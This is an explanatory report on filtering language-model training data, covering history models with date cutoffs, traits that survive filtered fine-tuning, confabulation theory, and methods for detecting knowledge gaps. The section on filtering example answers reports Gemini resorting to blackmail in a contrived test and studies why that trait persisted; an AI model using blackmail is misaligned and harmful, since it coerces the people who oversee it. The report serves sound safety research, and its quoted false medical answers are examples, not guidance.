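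Researchers can use history models to test whether a model arrives on its own at ideas from after its cutoff. A current model told to pretend it lives in 1930 is no substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, such instructions do not reliably suppress later knowledge.

Levine and colleagues gave models trained on text from before 1931 a standard test of short programming problems in Python, a language released in 1991. Each prompt included some solved problems as examples, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The pre-1931 models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but improved slowly with scale.

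Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It repeated the function with a minus sign instead of a plus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but the prompt supplied all of the Python. The model had to contribute only the idea that decoding reverses encoding, which it could have learned from texts about ciphers written long before 1930.

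Levine and colleagues also compared talkie with a twin trained on modern web pages. The two did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, which old books teach as well as new ones. Talkie did clearly worse on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that badly transcribed pages and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

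A larger model might do better, and in April 2026 the team hoped to release one comparable to GPT-3 that summer. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter version among the largest history models.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test: whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and they had tried to explain this with an unseen planet and with a small change to Newton's law. A model trained on their books would have the clue, along with several candidate explanations and little data to choose between them. The right explanation would not be among the candidates, so the model would have to invent it before it could weigh it against the others.

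Michael Hla's GPT-1900, also called Machina Mirabilis, is a smaller attempt in this direction. It has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of old text, and then on physics texts. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reinforcement learning then taught the model to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

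These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of discovery. Someone who knew twentieth-century physics chose the observations, which removes much of the difficulty, because physicists in 1900 didn't know which anomalies would turn out to matter. If training also rewards explanations for being close to the modern one, it gives the model information about the answer.

Leakage is another possible explanation. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, so the project built a separate series of models from stricter data. The project also includes *GPT-1905*, which has the same design and was trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. That corpus covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. Comparing the two cutoffs could show how much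 those five years of physics help a model reach Einstein's ideas, if both models get the same later training.

### Traits that survive the filtering of example answers

Developers have run into a similar problem when filtering post-training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model, called the teacher. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini models' safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) found that deleting the example answers that show an unwanted trait, an obvious way to remove it, often works surprisingly badly.

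The researchers studied three traits. Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026, expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. To find the source of these traits, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an openly released model, and fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to them. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the researchers used Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models.

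They then tried to find the prompts that mattered. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the date confusion, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The result for blackmail was the same with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

If the examples of how to treat a date are deleted, the model still has more than 9,000 answers from the same teacher, from which it can infer how that teacher would have treated one. If they are replaced, the model has examples that contradict that inference. Models can infer general traits from narrow examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could afterwards report that they were risky.

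Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for the failure of filtering. The table gives the bearing of the experiments on each.

| Explanation | Proposed mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Faint signs of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | A teacher that started from the same initial weights passes on traits through unrelated text | Unlikely, since teacher and student started from different weights |
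| Character from pretraining | Fine-tuning leads the model to adopt a Gemini character that it learned about in pretraining | A simple version is unlikely, since the three traits behave differently |
| Character from fine-tuning | The model infers what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers, and that assistant has the trait | Still possible |
| Open-ended prompts | The examples don't settle how to behave, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for distress |
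| Misleading prompts | The selection of prompts causes the trait even if every answer is good | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would produce the trait | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, since other teachers' answers removed them |

Distress, by contrast, decreased when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

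These are early results from an informal research update, and the researchers chose most of the prompt groups by guessing what might matter. The results also concern habits of behaviour, which affect many answers at once, whereas a removed fact such as a date may affect none of the remaining text.

### Rules, near-copies and arbitrary details

A model can recover a removed rule when the remaining text contains enough other consequences of it. Models recovered Misra and Mahowald's construction partly because other English phrases follow the same pattern, and they recovered a teacher model's habits because those habits appeared throughout thousands of its answers. Near-copies are recoverable because most of the content stayed in the corpus. To prevent either kind of recovery, a developer has to filter much more than the target topic, which also weakens the model's knowledge of neighbouring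 subjects.

An arbitrary detail usually has no other consequences. For example, training a model on some of the random birth years that Deeb and Roger used barely helped it with the rest. A model can recover only the details that left traces elsewhere, like the treaty that ended a toll. The number of traces matters more than whether the removed item looks like a fact or a rule. Einstein's theory is a rule, but the books of 1911 contained few of its distinctive consequences.

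Most practical knowledge combines general principles with specific details. A laboratory procedure follows general principles of chemistry, which a filtered model may know or infer, but it also involves particular temperatures, quantities and timings. Suppose a procedure depends on ten such details, and the documents kept in the training data narrow each to four equally likely values. If the details are independent, 20 bits of uncertainty remain, and a model will guess all ten correctly about once in a million attempts.

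This protection depends on what the user can test. If the user can check each detail separately, they can find the right one of four values after at most three failures, and the whole procedure after at most 30. If they can only see whether the complete procedure works, they may have to try hundreds of thousands of combinations. A filter that removes arbitrary details therefore gives the most protection where experiments are slow and expensive and it is hard to tell why one failed.

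## Confabulation about missing topics

When a user asks a filtered model for a removed detail that it cannot reconstruct, it may give a specific, false answer. Ordinary models do the same with facts they have not learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

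### Why a model answers at all

A language model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, and it has no separate output for missing data. Suppose the prompt is "The Treaty of Lindmark was signed on". The kept corpus contains thousands of similar sentences about other treaties, and nearly all of them continue with a date, because people who start such a sentence usually know how it ends. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that if a model's training text contains no sentences that break off with an admission of ignorance, the model is unlikely to produce one.

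The filtered model therefore puts most of its probability on dates, spread thinly over many of them. To write an answer, the software picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Once it has picked "9", a month becomes likely, and after "May" a year does. The finished date reads as confidently as one that appeared a hundred times in the training data. The model's probabilities may accurately reflect its ignorance, with no single date above a fraction of a percent, but the sentence doesn't show those probabilities.

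### Errors, guesses and lies

Researchers usually call any plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination. The term is broader than confabulation because it also covers miscounted letters and mistakes copied from the training data. If a surviving history book misprints the treaty's date as 1878 and the model repeats it, the model has made an honest error, because its false answer has a source. If the model says that it has no record of the signing but that the treaty probably dates from 1873, because the last battle was that October, it has made a guess and marked it as one. A model lies only if it has the right date and gives another, which is a form of concealment.

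Kalai and Vempala mention a looser usage, in which a model lies whenever it contradicts its training data. If the data contain only facts, every falsehood counts as a lie. This usage would not distinguish a model that was never trained on text about the treaty from one that conceals the date.

Confabulated answers often change when the question is repeated, as the three birthdays did. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* includes this variation in its description of confabulation. Variation is a useful sign but not a reliable one, because a filtered model may give the same wrong answer every time if the kept text makes that answer much more likely than the other wrong answers.

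### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala asked how often a pretrained model must invent facts even if its training data contain no mistakes. Their argument is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no rule that a model could learn. It relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the chance that the next item from a source will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

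Suppose a corpus contains 10 million question-and-answer pairs about people's birthdays, and 2 million of these are about people who appear only once. If someone removes one pair at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the rest of the corpus has no information about the person in that pair. Almost the same chance applies to a new question from the same source, so about 20 percent of new questions will be about people the model has never read about.

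The argument also depends on the model being calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when the forecast gives a 30 percent chance. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a systematic mismatch with the training text raises the average penalty. Since birthday questions in the corpus are answered with dates, a calibrated model will also answer with dates, even for people it has never read about. With 365 dates to choose from, it will almost always get those people's birthdays wrong, so about 20 percent of its answers should be false.

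Kalai and Vempala's original result does not cover prompts or admissions of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues extended it to both. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training pairs about people who appear once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of pairs, and δ is the model's miscalibration. In the example, *s* is 0.2, *m* is 364 and *N* is 10 million, which gives

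0.200 − 0.005 − 0.042 − δ = 0.153 − δ.

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give false birthdays at least 15.3 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method would keep the rate below about 20.4 percent. With only 10,000 pairs, the third term would be about 0.9, so the formula would guarantee nothing.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones, if half of the statements to be sorted are true. The two rates are linked because a model can sort statements by checking which ones it considers probable, so a model that wrote only true statements could also sort them. If nothing distinguishes real birthdays from invented ones, the model can sort them no better than chance, and nearly every birthday it writes will be false.

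This explains why models rarely make up the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the corpus. Models do make up references, but Kalai and Vempala note that most books and articles are cited more than once, so statistics alone do not force these errors.

The formula also works poorly for exact predictions. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to fit precise coefficients for the share of once-only facts and for miscalibration, but the coefficients varied widely with model type, model size and the data. The paper relies only on the general relationship.

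### Topics that were never sampled

These results assume that the training data are a random sample from the same source as the questions. A filter breaks this assumption. Suppose the developer deletes every pair about people born in Lindmark. The share of once-only facts in the rest of the corpus may still be 20 percent. But no facts about people from Lindmark remain, so their share is zero divided by zero and the formula gives no estimate for them.

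Calibration doesn't extend to missing topics either. Pretraining matches a model's probabilities to the text in the corpus, and the filtered corpus contains no questions about people from Lindmark. The model could answer such questions with dates, admissions of ignorance or nonsense, and training would not have penalized any of these. Kalai and Vempala expect invented answers to be even more common when prompts come from a different source than the training data. One of their examples is a request for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", which may have no true completion. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as a separate cause of errors, but they don't derive a rate.

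A result from Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, fits removed topics better because it does not require calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that makes new statements will, with high probability, make some false ones, and a larger corpus alone cannot prevent this.

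The same assumptions give an estimate for the treaty. If a model gives unseen statements a total probability of *q*, and a share *r* of unseen statements is true, its expected rate of false statements is *q*(1 − *r*). Suppose the model answers with a date from the 1870s 90 percent of the time and otherwise answers "I don't know." Only one of the decade's 3,652 days is correct, so *r* is 1/3,652 and the expected rate of false answers is just under 90 percent. That rate depends almost entirely on *q*, how often the model gives a date at all, which researchers have to measure because the theory doesn't predict it.

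The estimate also doesn't account for models reconstructing removed facts from the remaining data. If surviving tax records make 1872 to 1875 much more likely than other years, the unseen dates are no longer equally likely to be true. The theory's definition of a fact also fits removed topics poorly. Das and Srivastava explain that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement is a fact if it occurs in the source of the training data. If that source is the filtered corpus, a model that correctly infers 1874 counts as hallucinating under this definition.

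### What filtered models write about medicine

Rathi and Radford tested how small models respond to open-ended health questions that people often type into search engines. The models had first trained on 460,000 example conversations. The judge marked with a yes or no whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct.

By all the figures Rathi and Radford give, correctness fell more than relevance or coherence. They report both a tenfold and an up to twentyfold fall in correctness, which may be because they tested two kinds of token filtering. That would not explain why they report a fourfold fall in relevance and coherence in the main text but a threefold fall in the caption.

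Under the judge's instructions, an answer counted as coherent if it read like fluent English, even if it made no logical sense. A threefold or fourfold fall in coherence therefore means that many answers were not fluent, so they don't meet the definition of confabulation. An answer could also count as correct without addressing the question, as long as its statements were true.

Rathi and Radford print the answers to five randomly chosen questions. None of the 15 answers from filtered models admits to not knowing, although the longer ones are cut off. Some are repetitive. Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the document-filtered model listed the types of lung cancer as "lung cancer, lung cancer, and lung cancer". Others are fluent but have little to do with the question. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking began:

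> "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute to the development of botulism."

The clearest confabulation came from the document-filtered model, which described diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) as a rare genetic disorder of the pancreas. The answer sounds researched because it includes a statistic, that the disorder affects about 1 in 1,000 people.

Several answers seem to draw on text that the filter kept. Rathi and Radford did not count mental illness or psychology as medicine, and the botulism answer would fit an article about teenagers' mental health. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models gave answers about low temperatures. The document-filtered model's answer was that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. The filter had removed much of the text about colds as an illness, but "cold" was still common in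 descriptions of the weather.

A larger filtered model would probably repeat itself less and write more fluently. That could make its false answers harder to recognise, since few users would believe the claim about botulism but many might believe the one about retinopathy.

### History models beyond their cutoff

Luo and colleagues tested history models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. They described each event, asked whether the model knew of it and, if so, asked for an explanation and the year. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and correct information that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only some correct new information.

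| Chat model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (1930) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

For events after the cutoff, at least 99 percent of the answers contained no correct new information. But the judge gave zero to invented stories, vague replies and repetitions of the question, and would have given zero to an honest "no", so the results do not show how often the models made something up.

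Some of the leaked answers that Luo and colleagues found also contain details that look invented. TypewriterLM's date for the founding of Czechoslovakia, November 27, matches neither the probable source in its corpus nor the usual date, October 28. Its output also included the claim that a "Conference of Nations" in Washington established the International Labour Organization in 1919, but the peace treaty negotiated in Paris created the organisation, and Washington hosted its first conference. Talkie's answer about the New Deal had the right year but the wrong origin, with the programme beginning when Congress set up a national economic council. A single sentence can therefore combine a leaked fact with a confabulated detail, and someone who checks only the year would miss the confabulation.

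False answers about later events are not always due to the gap, because these models also do badly on periods that their corpora cover. TypewriterLM met the strict standard for only 6.2 percent of events before its cutoff. Another version of it defined a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive", although its corpus must contain many mentions of carts. A history model may also answer wrongly because it treats 1913 as the present, which is an outdated belief rather than an invention. To measure confabulation properly, researchers would have to compare the rates of confident false answers about events before and after the cutoff.

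### How scoring rewards guesses

The statistical argument applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that models need not invent answers after that stage. A system could look up answers in a database, use a calculator for sums and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would not be calibrated in their sense, because it would decline where ordinary text gives an answer. Post-training moves models in this direction. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

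Developers, however, choose between models and training methods partly by their scores on public tests, and most of these tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine marked every answer right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. If a filtered model has narrowed the treaty's date to four equally likely years, a guess earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

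A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and declining earns 0, then a model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and guessing among the four years loses 2 points on average, so the model should decline.

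In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring rule in each one. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose. But when the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

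The same study tested a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty, it improved the scores. For a removed topic, the method should catch invented answers that change from one attempt to the next, but it would miss a false answer that the remaining training text makes especially likely.

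None of these questions were about deliberately removed topics. A developer who filters out a subject may also leave it out of post-training, and the model's behaviour on that subject will then depend on habits it learned elsewhere. If being scored on history and geography questions has taught it to guess, it will probably guess about the missing subject too.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts and on refusals

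Example answers used in post-training can also encourage models to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied models fine-tuned on facts that were new to them. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, this training can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. One plausible reason is that the model learns to give specific answers that its weights don't support, and then does the same on other questions.

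If that is right, the same post-training data could affect a filtered model and its unfiltered baseline differently. An example answer that dates the Treaty of Lindmark to 1874 would reinforce a fact the baseline learned in pretraining, but it would train the filtered model to state a date without any basis. Developers could reduce this risk by also filtering the post-training data, or by replacing such answers with admissions of ignorance.

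Teaching a filtered model when to decline may be easier than expected. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions in a single sentence and to respond normally to general requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the baseline, without refusing notably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing general requests almost as often as health questions. It became more selective when the researchers trained it to produce a special refusal marker instead of a sentence.

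Rathi and Radford suspect that token removal helps because the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. Unfamiliar words are a strong cue when a filter has removed nearly all of medicine, including its vocabulary. The cue would be much weaker for the treaty, because "When was the Treaty of Lindmark signed?" contains only one unfamiliar word. A model that declined every question containing an unfamiliar name would also refuse many that it could answer from the prompt.

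This training taught the models to refuse questions about a subject, which is different from teaching them to recognise what they don't know. The unfiltered baseline also learned to refuse health questions, including ones it could have answered.

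## Detecting what a model was not taught

Finding a gap in a model's knowledge from the outside is a separate problem from determining whether the model's activations register it. A model could have a clear internal signal that the Treaty of Lindmark is unfamiliar and still answer 1873 when asked about it. An auditor could also establish that a model knows nothing about the treaty even if the model has no such signal.

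### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used existing sparse autoencoders to search for features that respond to known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. They ranked features by their weakest result across the four categories, so that a feature specific to basketball would not rank highly.

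The best features worked for all four categories. One responds to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The invented titles use only common words, so the features must depend on the combination. The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features responded to these more often, and the known-name features less often. This is the closest the study comes to testing a gap in training data, although some of the titles may also appear in older text.

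The autoencoders were trained on versions of the models that had only been pretrained. The signal therefore forms without any training that rewards a model for recognizing what it doesn't know, and a filtered model could have it too. Later fine-tuning seems to teach the model to use the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-weight chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made the model refuse much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

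Part of the mechanism is known. When a model answers a question about a person, attention heads in its later layers collect facts from the position of the person's name. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduces their attention even to known ones. But the signal only slightly influences what the model reports about itself. The smaller Gemma model still leaned towards yes when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

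Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism, which appears to make declining the default. Features associated with being unable to answer are active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of such a person. If researchers switch on the familiar-name features, it names a sport, apparently at random. The mechanism can also fail without interference when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

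A leaky filter could create the same situation. Suppose a few surviving documents mention the Treaty of Lindmark without dating it. The name may then be familiar enough to suppress a refusal when the model is asked for the date, even though the weights don't contain it. A filter that removes most of a topic might therefore lead to more invented answers than one that removes all of it. Nobody seems to have tested this on filtered models.

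### Confidence and repeated answers

Other methods estimate a model's confidence in a particular answer. The simplest is to ask the model how sure it is. Another is to compute the answer's perplexity, which is low when the model gave each token a high probability. Perplexity can miss uncertainty, because a model can be confident about each token it produces and still be uncertain about what its answer should mean (*Do small language models know what they don't know?*, 2026).

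Semantic entropy addresses this by comparing several answers to the same question. Researchers sort the answers into groups with the same meaning and compute

*H* = −Σ *q_c* log₂ *q_c*,

where *q_c* is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a filtered model dates the treaty five times, replying "1873", "in 1873", "It was signed in 1873", "1874" and "1869". The first three answers mean the same thing, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 1.37 bits. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, if they all differed. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed the measure in 2024, showed that it detects confabulations in particular, which are only some of the false answers that models give.

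*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods of detecting false answers on 17 datasets. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The table shows five of the methods, with results averaged over eight question-answering datasets. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between repeated answers to the same question, and SAPLMA is a classifier trained on a model's activations for labelled true and false examples.

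| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 68.5 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

Semantic entropy did worst of the five in three of the models, perhaps partly because of the choice of datasets. Several supply a passage to read or a list of options, so many of the errors probably come from misreading rather than from missing facts. SAPLMA did best, but Li and colleagues fitted it to 60 percent of each dataset and tested it on other questions from the same one. A developer who wanted to detect invented answers about a removed topic would have to fit the classifier to other topics, and its advantage might then shrink. For comparison, the best single feature Ferrando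 and colleagues found for predicting wrong answers in an earlier and smaller Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 73.2 on their own questions.

None of these tests used a deliberately removed topic. If the remaining text leads a filtered model to give the same wrong year every time, its semantic entropy will be zero. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that has learned to reply "I don't know" does so with high confidence, so its honest refusals look the same as confident correct answers on measures based on output probabilities. Anyone using such a measure has to separate out the refusals first, as Li and colleagues did by excluding them.

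A warning signal can also exist without affecting the answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* cites work by Slobodkin and colleagues, who found signs that models represent whether a question is answerable even when they invent an answer.

### Recognising a removed subject

A developer may want a filtered model to recognise every question about the removed subject so that it can refuse to answer, but the filter removed the text from which the model would have learned what the subject is. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models could still recognise such questions.

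Linear probes were trained on about 2 million labelled tokens to classify each token as medical or not. They were only slightly less accurate on filtered models than on the unfiltered baseline. The gap was wider for small models trained with token filtering, but it shrank as the models grew. These results don't show that the filtered models had a concept of medicine, because with so many labelled examples a probe could learn much of the medical vocabulary by itself, provided that the activations distinguish one word from another.

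In a harder test, Rathi and Radford fitted probes to models with 61 million weights to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The probes did much worse on the models trained with token filtering than on the baseline, although they could still tell either field from non-medical text. They did about as well on the document-filtered model as on the baseline. A developer who removed both fields token by token might therefore be unable to teach the model to refuse questions about infections while attempting those about the brain. Rathi and Radford did not report this test for larger models, where the difference may be smaller.

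Refusal training gave a different ranking. Token removal did best, and document filtering did worst because the model also refused many general requests. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it has not, which fits the results for token removal. Because a placeholder replaces each medical token, a word such as "catheter" almost never appears in the model's input, and the model's internal representation of the word stays close to its random starting point. Under loss masking, the model still reads the word as context, so the word is more familiar. The explanation also fits the model's failure to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, since text on both subjects consists largely of untrained words.

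Document filtering leaves far more medical vocabulary in place. Rathi and Radford found medical tokens in about 77 percent of the documents in their corpus, but their document classifier flagged only 18 percent. So at least 59 percent of the documents contained medical tokens and stayed in the training data. A model trained on these documents sees medical words many times but misses most of the text that explains them. It lacks the baseline's medical knowledge and can't use unfamiliar words as a cue for when to refuse, which may be why it also refuses ordinary questions.

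Yet probes could pick out medical text in the document-filtered model almost as well as in the baseline. The information was available in its activations, but refusal training used it poorly. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a developer can teach a model to act on the same distinction.

Earlier work on toxic language seemed to show the opposite. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025) both found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity, which made it harder to teach them to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford argue that the two cases differ because toxic text is made of ordinary words. A filtered model has read every word of a threat such as "I know where your children go to school" in harmless sentences. It lacks examples of those words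 used as a threat, and the sentence contains no unfamiliar token that would help the model detect one.

If that is right, a removed subject will be easy to recognise when it has its own vocabulary, as virology does. Fraud and manipulation mostly lack one. Computer hacking may fall in between, since malicious programs use many of the same commands as harmless ones. Ferrando and colleagues found features that respond to unfamiliar combinations of familiar words, which might help in such cases. But those combinations were names, and an unfamiliar use of ordinary language may not produce the same signal.

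### Surprise around a cutoff date

An auditor can look for a gap from outside by measuring how low a probability the model assigns to a text about the subject. The auditor needs access to these probabilities, but the model does not need to answer questions, so the method works on models straight after pretraining.

Luo and colleagues present each event in the same form: "What do you think about the following event", then a short description, then the words "This took place in" and the year. They score only the description and the part with the year, using

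surprise = *L* / (ln 2 · *B*),

where *L* is the sum of the penalties on that text and *B* is its length in bytes. Most software computes the penalties with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models comparable even if they split the text into different tokens.

For example, "The Treaty of Lindmark is signed. This took place in 1874." is 58 bytes long. If a model's penalties add up to 48, its surprise is 48 / (0.693 × 58), or 1.19 bits per byte. If another model's penalties add up to 64, its surprise is 1.59 bits per byte.

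The year itself has little effect on these figures. Suppose the unfiltered baseline gives 1874 a probability of 0.5 and the filtered model gives it 0.01. The year then adds 1 bit to the baseline's total and 6.6 bits to the filtered model's. Spread over the whole text, that 5.6-bit difference is only about 0.1 bits per byte. The measure mainly captures whether the names, words and kinds of event are familiar to the model, so it is better at detecting broad gaps than single missing facts.

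Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", grouped by decade. Surprise rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same for several history models with their own benchmark, HISTORY-EVENT, which has 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. The table gives average surprise in bits per byte. TimeCapsuleLLM is the model trained on London texts.

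| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned on 1,030 examples | 1913 | 1.958 | 2.540 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

Later events might be harder for any model to predict, so Luo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 2023 cutoff. Its surprise stayed roughly flat over the period and fell slightly for more recent decades. The rise in the history models' surprise therefore reflects their training data.

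The level of surprise alone is a poor guide. Fine-tuning on 1,030 examples raised TypewriterLM's surprise by more than half, even for events in its corpus, without changing the ratio. The fine-tuned model's surprise is higher for events before its cutoff than the base model's is for events after it. An auditor should therefore compare subjects within one model. The ratio can also mislead. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio in the table, probably because it is a weak model with high surprise for most history, rather than because more modern text leaked into its corpus.

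The history models' surprise also starts to rise shortly before the cutoff, probably because people go on writing about an event for decades. A corpus that ends in 1913 contains many books about the 1860s but only the earliest accounts of 1912. Coverage of the years just before a cutoff is therefore naturally thin, which makes it harder to tell where the deliberate gap begins.

Differences in style can also look like missing knowledge. Luo and colleagues kept only the questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, that covered timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. This made little difference to most models' scores. They then had a modern model rewrite 2,048 of the questions in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the accuracy of Qwen3 4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent. An auditor who tested TypewriterLM only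 in modern wording would have mistaken some of its trouble with the style for a lack of common sense.

### What a low leakage score can prove

Average surprise can rise sharply at a cutoff even if a few later events leaked into the corpus. To find individual leaks, Luo and colleagues used the recall test, in which a model must explain an event and give its year. They started from the same 2,344 events and dropped 196 whose descriptions contained a year. They also dropped events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could not date and explain correctly, which left 1,744. The test is therefore biased towards events that a modern model recalls well.

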